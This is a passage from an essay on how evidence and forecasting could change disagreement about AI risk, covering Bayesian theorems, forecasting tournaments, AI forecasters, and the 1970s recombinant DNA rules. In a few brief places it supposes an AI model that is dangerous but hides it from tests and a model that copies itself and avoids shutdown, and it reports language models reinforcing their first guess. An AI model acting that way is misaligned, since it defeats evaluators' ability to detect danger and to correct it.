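A single result can easily mislead. In Francetich and Kreps's example, Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded so that a five comes up one time in five instead of one in six. If the die is loaded, there is still an 80% chance that her next throw will show another number, which would lower her estimate to 9.6%. A five would raise it to 11.8%. Her estimate after throwing a loaded die would average just over 10%, so the throw moves her toward the truth on average, even though it will probably move her slightly away from it.

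Good evidence is also unlikely to lead anyone far astray, however much of it they see. In the high-risk world, the sceptic starts with odds of 9 to 1 against the truth. These odds stay the same on average as evidence comes in, so the chance that they ever reach 999 to 1 is at most 9/999, or about 1%.

All of this assumes that people know how accurate the tool is. Suppose the sceptic believes the 80% figure, but a developer has trained the tool to be reassuring, and in the high-risk world it gives a warning only 20% of the time. The sceptic's average posterior in that world is then 0.08, so on average the tool leads the sceptic away from the truth, even though the sceptic reasons perfectly.

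### What two people who disagree expect of each other

The worried person thinks a "high risk" report has a probability of 0.68, whereas the sceptic gives it only 0.26. But the worried person also knows that the sceptic will update from a starting estimate of 0.10, and so expects the sceptic to end up, on average, at 0.68 × 0.31 + 0.32 × 0.03, or about 0.22. The sceptic expects the worried person to fall from 0.80 to 0.26 × 0.94 + 0.74 × 0.50, or about 0.61. Both are reasoning correctly when they expect the tool to move the other person's estimate partway towards their own.

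Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove a general version of this. When two people disagree, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other closer to their own prior. One source is *more informative* than another if somebody could produce the second by adding noise to the first. For example, if a tool is right 95% of the time, reversing one in six of its reports at random makes it right 80% of the time. The table shows what the two people expect at different levels of accuracy.

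| How often the tool is right | Where the worried person expects the sceptic to end up | Where the sceptic expects the worried person to end up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 65% | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 95% | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.10 |

A tool with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so nobody changes their estimate. With 100% accuracy, it settles the question, and the worried person expects the sceptic to become certain of the high-risk world with probability 0.8 and of the low-risk world with probability 0.2. On average, the worried person therefore expects the sceptic's final estimate of the high-risk world to be 0.8, the worried person's own prior.

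The reasoning is simplest when people update by taking a weighted average of their old estimate and the evidence. If Anne and Bob start with different estimates, Anne expects the evidence to match hers on average, since otherwise she would already have a different estimate. If Bob gives the evidence a weight of α, she expects his new estimate to be (1 − α) × his old estimate + α × her old estimate. Better evidence deserves more weight, so she expects it to bring him closer to her view.

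Both people therefore expect to disagree less after seeing the evidence, although a particular report can still widen their disagreement. If one person starts at 0.01 and the other at 0.10, a "high risk" report moves them to about 0.04 and 0.31, which triples the gap between them.

### When the evidence can drive them apart

With only two possible worlds, the theorem needs no conditions on the order of the worlds or reports. With three or more, Kartik and colleagues rely on two ordering conditions. First, for any two worlds, the more worried person must give the riskier one at least as high odds against the safer one as the other person does. Second, it must be possible to order the reports from most reassuring to most alarming so that, for any two worlds, replacing a report with a more alarming one never raises the odds of the safer world against the riskier one.

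Tests of AI models could easily break the condition on reports. Suppose that a model is either safe (a 0.5% risk), visibly flawed (10%) or dangerous but good at hiding it (60%), and that only a visibly flawed model fails the test. The worried person assigns these possibilities probabilities of 0.05, 0.75 and 0.20, for an overall risk of about 20%. The sceptic assigns them 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, for about 2.5%. The sceptic is 92% sure that the model will pass. But if it does, the worried person will conclude that it is probably dangerous and raise their estimate to 48%. So the sceptic should expect the test to move the worried person's estimate further from their own, to about 45% on average. Kartik and colleagues give an abstract counterexample with the same structure.

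The theorem also requires the two people to agree about how the evidence is produced, an assumption that *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states explicitly. Suppose the worried person suspects that developers interfere with the tool most when they have most to hide. That person might then expect reassuring reports to be more common in the high-risk world, in which case a reassuring report would rationally make them more worried while it calmed the sceptic. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) similarly concludes from earlier work that rational people apparently move apart on the same evidence only if they are uncertain about something else as well, which here is whether developers have interfered with the tool. Many arguments about AI risk seem to involve this kind of added uncertainty, which may partly explain why real forecasters have failed to converge.

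Another assumption is that neither person changes their prior on learning the other's. This makes sense if they start from different assumptions about the world, but less sense if they share the same assumptions and disagree only because each has seen evidence the other hasn't. In that case, according to *The Complexity of Agreement*, a person who announces an estimate of 90% should expect the other's next estimate to average 90%, even if it was far lower before. But the listener's reply should be just as persuasive to the first person. A worried person who thinks sceptics are merely uninformed should therefore ask what the sceptics might know.

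### What this does to the hope for restraint

People who already think the risk is high can rationally hope that better analysis will produce restraint. Someone who thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the risk is high should expect a good analytical tool to make sceptics more worried, and a better tool to worry them even more. Finnveden, for example, expects that well-calibrated beliefs would greatly reduce the chance of an AI takeover.

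A sceptic can rationally hope for the opposite from the same tool, expecting it to calm worried people and perhaps prevent a pause that the sceptic considers pointless. A sceptic and a worried person could even fund it together. An undecided person who gives the high-risk world a probability of 0.45 should expect the sceptic's probability to rise to about 0.16 and the worried person's to fall to about 0.71, while expecting no average change in their own.

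The tool has the most effect on whoever is wrong. In the high-risk world, the sceptic's belief rises by 0.15 on average and the worried person's by 0.05. In the low-risk world, the worried person's belief falls by 0.21, while the sceptic's falls by less than 0.02 because it was already close to zero. Whether to back such a tool therefore depends partly on whether the people in charge of AI are mostly worried or mostly sceptical.

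If both sides expect future evidence to vindicate them, they may also put off a compromise. Yildiz (2004), in *Waiting to Persuade*, models negotiators who are too optimistic about their bargaining power but learn as they go. If they are patient enough, they can delay an agreement for a very long time. Disputes about AI risk differ in that they are partly about facts, but each camp has a similar reason to wait if it expects new evidence to help its case.

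### Whether people who expect the advice should already agree with it

Goldhaber and Dai hope that wise AI advisers would warn against a dangerous race. One objection is that anyone who expects a wise adviser to urge a slowdown should already believe that a slowdown is right.

Suppose a chief executive is 90% sure that the adviser would urge a slowdown. The executive would be 95% confident that a slowdown was right after hearing that advice, and 20% confident after hearing the opposite advice. By the average-posterior rule, the executive's confidence now should be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 88%. If the executive says it is only 30%, at least one of these numbers is wrong, and the executive can correct it before anyone builds the adviser.

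This depends on the executive trusting the adviser. Carlsmith generally recommends taking into account now what you expect to believe later, but makes an exception for cases like a phobia of flying. Someone with this phobia knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane, but that is no reason to raise their estimate today. Similarly, an executive who expects the adviser to be persuasive rather than right needn't agree with it in advance. But that executive isn't expecting wise advice, and most people who hope for restraint want the adviser to be more than persuasive.

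A better reply is that the right choice may change before the adviser gives any advice. In Carlsmith's stag hunt, slowing down may become the right choice only once the rival country has consulted an adviser too. So a person can consistently think that a slowdown would be wrong today but that wise advisers would urge one if everybody had them. It would still be inconsistent to be undecided about the danger while feeling sure that the advisers will confirm it.

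The objection also barely weakens the hope of changing other people's minds. The worried person already gives the high-risk world a probability of 0.8 without the tool, and they can expect the sceptic to move from 0.10 to 0.22 without contradicting themselves.

### How people and AI systems revise beliefs in practice

People don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, so they may not have the expectations that the theorems describe. Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, tested whether they do, using about 600 people recruited online in the United States. The experiment used twelve true-or-false statements, such as that the US government spent more than 10% of its 2023 budget on foreign aid.

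One group of participants gave an initial probability for each statement, saw a signal that was right either 65% or 90% of the time, and then gave a new probability. Members of a second group gave their own probability for a statement, then learned the initial probability that some earlier participants had all given and how accurate those participants' signals were, but not which signals they had received. They then predicted those participants' average new probability. A third group made similar predictions about one person at a time, but did see that person's signal. Participants in every group could win a $10 bonus under rules that rewarded honest answers.

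When predictors had nearly the same prior as the people they were judging, they expected little change on average, in line with the average-posterior rule. The expected change was indistinguishable from zero for the less accurate signal and about 5 percentage points for the more accurate one. When their priors differed, they expected the others to move towards their own view, as Kartik and colleagues would predict, and they expected this even for politically charged statements.

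But the predictors expected better evidence to make surprisingly little difference. They thought the 65% signal would close the gap by about 12 points and the 90% signal by about 17. In the example of the worried person and the sceptic, the sceptic should move by about 2 points after the 65% signal and 27 after the 90% signal. The more accurate signal had a large extra effect only when the two priors were more than 40 points apart, and it had essentially no extra effect for the political statements.

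Agranov and Detkova attribute most of this to what participants thought others would do with a given signal. Participants gave both their priors and the evidence only about half the weight that Bayes' rule requires, so their answers tended to be pulled towards 50%. They expected other people's answers to be pulled even further. This weakens the support for the theorem somewhat, because a shift towards 50% would bring many pairs of people closer together whatever the evidence was.

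If worried people make the same mistake about sceptics, they will underestimate how much a more accurate tool could achieve, and may not bother to build one or show its results to people who disagree. They may also take claims of certainty too seriously. Participants who had claimed to be 100% certain lowered their probability to 63%, on average, after a signal that contradicted them. But AI risk is a harder case, because nobody can look up the answer or say exactly how accurate the evidence is.

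AI systems can break the average-posterior rule too. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4, by having them reason at length about forecasting questions, opinions from an online debating forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. A separate model rated their confidence at the beginning and the end. The models tended to become more confident of whatever they had started with, whereas under the rule their starting beliefs would not have predicted the direction of the change. Forecasting was one of the areas where this was most common.

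He and colleagues found that this tendency went with lower accuracy, which suggests that the models were often just sticking to their first guess. Without that finding, the tendency could have been harmless, since a model whose first guesses are too cautious should become more confident as it considers the evidence. Newer models may do better. An AI adviser that still had this tendency would tend to strengthen whatever opinion about AI risk it started with.

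## What forecasters and AI forecasting systems have said about the risk

People who disagree about AI risk should each expect good evidence to bring the other side closer to their own view. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people with very different estimates of the risk and offered them money for being persuasive. Their estimates hardly changed after months of argument.

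### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology, and 80 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well in forecasting contests, mostly on questions that resolve within two years. Over four stages of forecasting and team discussion, the participants estimated the chance of various global disasters and answered dozens of shorter-run questions.

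The organisers could not reward participants for correct forecasts about extinction by 2100, so they offered bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting other people's forecasts, both of which they could measure sooner.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, and few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so part of the disagreement was probably about how fragile the world is in general.

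A difference this large could change which policy is best. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, someone who cares mainly about the survival of civilisation should wait to launch superintelligence when the risk is above about 1%, which lies between the two medians. The comparison is rough because that threshold applies to the risk of launching now, while a forecast for 2100 includes futures in which superintelligence arrives late or never, and allows for whatever precautions the forecaster expects people to take. When the superforecasters assumed that AI able to replace human labour or transform the economy would arrive by 2070, their estimate more than quadrupled to over 1.5%, which is above the threshold.

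Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. The organisers were testing whether this skill is an early sign of reliability about the distant future. If it is, the result supports the lower estimates. But the skill may only show how well someone understood the other participants. Nearly half of them were superforecasters, who mostly gave low estimates, so a participant with low estimates could have done well just by assuming that most others agreed.

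The experts' figure is open to doubt too. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusual in other ways. The wording of the question can also greatly affect the answers. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the question offered examples of very unlikely events and used odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expects wording to affect experts and superforecasters less, which is plausible, but even a tenfold effect would be larger than the difference between the two groups.

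### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Some participants blamed the format for the lack of agreement. They described slow written exchanges with teammates they knew only by username, and one often waited more than a week for a reply. The institute's next project, in April and May 2023, dealt with many of these complaints. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI, as described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. For eight weeks, the two groups read background material and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31.

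The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 started at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six members who lowered their estimates cited a change outside the project: policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement.

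The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the median pair's disagreement by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

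The average-posterior rule helps explain why the expected effect is so small. The sceptics gave such a finding a probability of about 1%, and it would raise their estimate of the risk about tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. A 1% chance of a 0.9-point rise adds less than 0.01 points to the change they should expect. A question can therefore have little value for settling an argument even if one possible answer would shock someone, because that person is nearly sure they won't get that answer.

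Rosenberg and colleagues deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly. Such people will rarely have a single question that could settle their disagreement, because if they did, they would already disagree less. The answers to several questions together might narrow it more, but nobody worked out by how much, because the questions overlap. For example, AI is more likely to seek power in a world where it can copy itself.

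The two groups agreed more than one would expect from their headline figures. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including a large fall in population or human well-being, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause one of them and the worried group 40%. Much of their disagreement was about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

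They also disagreed about what kind of argument to trust. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried group started from the observation that other large animals have often died out when humans arrived. More data about current AI models would do little to settle which starting point is better.

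Some sceptics found even their own estimates uncomfortably high. One wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%, since both are "too damn high". Such sceptics may support precautions without first agreeing on a number. They would probably not support a long pause, which a risk of 0.12% doesn't justify on most of the assumptions in the earlier calculations.

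### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these answers with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

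| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On average, the experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. This is evidence for the experts' view of AI progress, but it is weaker than four independent results would be, because the same general advance in AI contributed to all four. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology. For example, their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters'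 was $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

The organisers had hoped to learn whose views about extinction to trust, but accuracy on the short-run questions had essentially no correlation with beliefs about any long-run risk. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't consistently give either high or low estimates. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, and until then the tournament can't show that either group's estimates of the danger are more accurate.

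### What the expert panel expects in 2026

The institute now surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of more than 300 AI experts and about 60 superforecasters. By asking them the same question more than once, it can measure how much events have changed their answers.

In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them fell by about half because the superforecasters' average rose more. Nine months of visible AI progress seem to have brought the two groups closer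 together, which the debates did not do. But a higher rating doesn't necessarily mean more concern about risk, since the question was about how much AI will matter, and most of the panel expects its effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be good.

The superforecasters seem to expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially all human work) much sooner than they did in 2022. They then gave a 13% chance that it would exist by 2070. In 2026, they gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it exists before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if that happens. The two forecasts used different definitions and some different people. Even so, the superforecasters thought in 2022 that extinction would be several times more likely if such AI came by 2070. Anyone who still holds that view has to raise their overall estimate of extinction risk, because such AI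 now looks much more likely to arrive by then.

The panel made its most direct forecasts of danger in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute's report on them, defines a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of all people die within five years. The median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will cause such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if AI matches or surpasses the best people by 2030. The median expert gives a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that AI will cause a smaller disaster by 2050, defined as an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

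The increase from 2% to 10% isn't a forecast of the benefit of slowing down. AI might be progressing slowly in 2030 because the technology turned out to be difficult, and a forecaster could infer something about the danger from that difficulty that they couldn't infer from a deliberate slowdown. The same panel also expects large benefits from rapid progress. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026) includes a ten-year rise in life expectancy among these benefits, which a slowdown might postpone.

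People who work on the problem full-time remain far more worried. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a summit on existential risk, most of them from AI safety and related fields, gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Such a summit attracts people who think the risk is high. Their question was also broader, and any comparison of these numbers should account for the different definitions.

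| Forecasters | Outcome by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 0.38% |
| Worried group, 2023 | AI causes extinction or a permanent collapse | 20% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | AI causes extinction or a permanent collapse | 0.12% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 25% |
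| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI causes the death of over 10% of people within five years | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI causes the death of over 10% of people within five years | 10% |

Only the question put to the summit attendees covers a future in which AI takes control but people survive, an outcome many would consider a catastrophe. In 2022, the superforecasters put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity at 2.13%, more than five times their estimate for extinction. A newspaper could make the same forecasters sound alarmed or relaxed, depending on which figure it reported as "the risk from AI".

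The panel's median expert and median superforecaster both give a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

### How good AI forecasters have become

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on the kinds of questions used in forecasting contests. The institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, uses questions from prediction markets and data series such as share prices. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

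Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the humans in this comparison had last made forecasts in 2024. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this gap becomes less reliable over time. The market questions are also easier than they sound, because entrants see the current market price and none of the benchmark's 527 entrants has demonstrably beaten that price.

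A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the first problem, since people and AI systems compete over the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system individually. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he concluded that it was now close, though by then he was working with an AI forecasting company.

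The questions in these contests are mostly about elections, prices, wars and similar near-term events. Deciding whether to slow AI also requires other kinds of forecast, for which the evidence is weaker.

One such need is judgement about extremes. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave language models the start of a series of numbers and asked for a range of later values, with probabilities across the range. For quantities whose growth accelerates and may then suddenly reverse, such as cases in an epidemic, the more capable models made worse long-range forecasts. They detected the growth, extended it, and put the top of their range far too high. On American measles data from 1928 to 1962, the more capable models forecast better two weeks ahead but worse 20 weeks ahead. When growth was steady rather than accelerating, they did better even if a crash followed.

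More knowledge didn't reliably fix this error. When forecasting Brazilian prices from the 1980s, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation but followed the trend anyway, and its central forecast was about seven million times too high. When Merrill and colleagues asked only whether a quantity would pass some ordinary level, the scores no longer showed the error, and in one set of tests the more capable models did better. Most forecasting benchmarks use yes-or-no questions like these. The experiments show that a model can rank higher on a benchmark while getting worse at forecasting extremes, but they did not test rare yes-or-no events such as extinction.

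AI systems are also weak at forecasting what would happen under a stated policy. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on questions of the form "if X happens, how likely is Y?", they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement, but thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters. A government also needs to know what a policy would cause, and even an accurate answer to such a question may not show that. For example, if a recession makes voters change the ruling party, the new party's victory will predict a bad economy without causing it. Researchers at the institute are studying the difference between prediction and causation with a strategy game, where they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

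AI forecasters may be more useful for smaller questions whose answers help estimate risk. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a test in which a language model simulated a panel of five experts and estimated how often a given AI agent would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, based on other agents' results. The estimates were well calibrated, typically to within a few percentage points. But the panel's ranges of plausible values contained the true figure in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks, which suggests that many were too narrow.

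### What AI forecasters conclude about AI

AI forecasters, like human ones, tend to underestimate AI. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, that year. It has since done so. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Those who overestimated it were mostly the heads of AI companies, and they did so only slightly. An AI forecaster's estimate of when dangerous systems will arrive is therefore probably too late.

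In July 2026, Alexander informally asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty that slowed AI and verified compliance by monitoring data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports their answers as 1% and 2.2%. These forecasts are about what governments will do, so they don't show whether the systems would rate AI as dangerous or a treaty as wise. A treaty could be badly needed and still be very unlikely.

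Alexander, who supports such a treaty, decided that the question was too unusual for the forecasters to be reliable, while admitting that he was rejecting their advice "the first time they really challenge my worldview". His reason was fair, since AI experts have beaten superforecasters at predicting AI before. But a government that wanted to race could give the same reason for ignoring a warning. If even an enthusiast for these tools sets them aside on this subject, ministers and executives with more at stake may well do so too.

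### Why a good record says little about a catastrophe

*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, a 2023 essay, points out that if a worldwide disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who always says roughly 0% will have a better record than one who correctly says 2%, until the disaster comes. The chance of getting through a decade without one is about 82%. Something similar happened on a small scale in the tournament, where a simple rule that predicted no change did better than the individual forecasters, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

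It is just as hard to tell from forecasters' records whether they exaggerate small risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true figure is lower, even if it is one in a million. If the questions cover the whole range of probabilities evenly, the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly. Reliably showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million questions with a common scoring rule based on logarithms, and about a trillion with the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome.

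These huge numbers depend on mixing a few rare events with many ordinary ones. A test made up entirely of rare events would need far fewer. If a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated disasters and none happened, that would be fairly strong evidence of exaggeration, because accurate forecasts would produce that result only about 5% of the time. The same test would need about 30,000 events to catch a forecaster who says one in 10,000 when the true probability is far lower. The institute is working on better methods for eliciting very low probabilities, which could help identify forecasters who are generally careless with small numbers.

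A good forecasting record on other subjects wouldn't show who is right about AI. A person can be excellent at judging floods and bank failures but have no insight into whether a superintelligent system would obey its makers. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of someone with a superb record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. Few people would believe it, because skill at one subject needn't carry over to a very different one.

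The same applies to AI forecasters. If one matched the best humans on thousands of short-run questions and then put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, its record would be a reason to trust how it handles ordinary evidence, but would help very little in judging whether 0.1% was closer to the truth than 5%.

### Whether such probabilities can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, or by deriving it from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do with asteroid impacts. AI extinction has no close precedent and no such theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. In the tournament, even the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

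They also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to enter the field, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to someone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, but almost no penalty for overestimating the chance of a rare event. An unsure forecaster therefore has a reason to choose the higher end of their range.

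Their conclusion also rests on the principle that a government owes people reasons when it limits their freedom, and that a forecast its author can't explain doesn't count as a reason. The principle doesn't stop companies from using the forecasts in their own decisions, so the argument is weaker against a developer's choice to hold back a model than against a law that forces the developer to.

Other critics focus on how numbers impress people. The writer Tim Harford, in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), mocks the practice of making up a number to avoid thinking through a complicated question. The computer scientist Ben Recht compares today's AI forecasts to 1970s computer models that predicted collapse from overpopulation. In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), he writes that charts and simulations give such predictions an "illusory objectivity". His warning about presentation is fair, but the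 failure of those models doesn't show whether the current forecasts are wrong.

If the estimates are unreliable, they can't justify reassurance either. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asks how they can say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk if nobody can estimate that risk. A company that cited the superforecasters' 0.38% as proof that its plans were safe would be relying on the same kind of guess as an activist who cites 25%.

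Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipate this. They decline to discuss why forecasts might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict others. This is a defensible rule for a liberal state about who must justify a law, but it is not evidence that the risk is low. Häggström's objection about consent also counts against the rule.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gives a more practical defence of forecasts in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argues that AI policymakers already assume the risk is large or small, usually without saying so, and that a published estimate gives others something specific to dispute. Karger doesn't claim that the figures are very precise, and says that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. On this view, the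 tournament's figures are useful mainly as a record of what different participants believe.

Another of the essay's readers argues that forecasts of AI risk lack a natural baseline, a problem that better-calibrated forecasters wouldn't solve. An analyst can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. The equivalent assumption doesn't work for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. Stating the policy that each forecast assumes would help, but that requires conditional and causal forecasting, which AI systems haven't yet been shown to do well.

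Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Their critic agrees but adds that the policies should also be good enough if the risk is high. More spending on safety research probably meets both conditions. A long pause doesn't meet the first if the sceptics are right, and developing AI at full speed doesn't meet the second if the worried group is right.

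## Cases in which risk analysis loosened or tightened restrictions

Governments and companies tend to act on narrow findings, such as whether a bacterium could start an epidemic or whether an AI model could help a beginner make a weapon, and seldom on estimates of the chance of extinction. Four cases show how narrow findings have affected restrictions: the rules on genetic engineering in the 1970s, a US government report on openly released AI models, and two decisions by OpenAI about its own models.

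Four cases can't show how often analysis leads to restraint. All are American, and in each a public decision followed the study of a risk, so studies that everyone ignored are missing. A different selection, perhaps including the safety reviews of particle colliders or METR's review of Anthropic, might give a different impression. Nobody can rerun these cases without the studies to see whether the decisions would have been the same. But it is possible to compare what people measured with what they did next, and to ask what else influenced them to do it.

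### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. They usually used *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape, settle in people's intestines and spread cancer. Others worried about giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying kinds of experiment until somebody had assessed the danger.

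The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, scientists meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched its estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Laboratories with NIH funding had to use one of four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to sealed rooms like those built for the deadliest germs (P4). Some experiments also required specially weakened bacteria, and the NIH banned a few kinds of experiment.

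These containment levels were mostly educated guesses. For example, the NIH required stricter containment for DNA from monkeys than for DNA from frogs, on the theory that DNA from our close relatives was more likely to carry something that could infect us, but nobody had measured whether the source of the DNA made any difference.

Over the next few years, new evidence lowered the estimated danger. Most of the work used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories for decades. When volunteers swallowed it, it generally disappeared from their intestines within days. In June 1977, specialists in gut bacteria and infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. A bacterium needs many genes working together to colonise people, cause disease and spread, and K-12 lacked several of them. The same year,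 biologists discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't remove, so a bacterium that picked up an animal gene usually couldn't make the protein. Roy Curtiss, who had been worried enough to build a weakened strain for safer experiments, told the head of the NIH that he no longer thought work with K-12 threatened the public.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, two NIH scientists, led the experiments that came closest to testing the original fear. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into K-12. A tiny dose of polyoma is enough to infect a mouse, so even a small danger should have been visible. Mice that ate the altered bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected. Some preparations that contained two linked copies of the viral DNA did infect mice, but far less readily than the virus itself. Critics pointed out that this was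 still a new route of infection. Most virologists concluded that handling a virus's DNA inside K-12 was safer than handling the virus itself, as laboratories were already doing.

The NIH relaxed its rules in steps. Revised guidelines that took effect in January 1979 lowered the containment level for many experiments and exempted others. A year later, the NIH allowed most work with K-12 at the lowest level, and soon exempted most of it altogether. Some scientists then proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but the NIH refused in 1982, so its grant-holders still had to follow the remaining rules.

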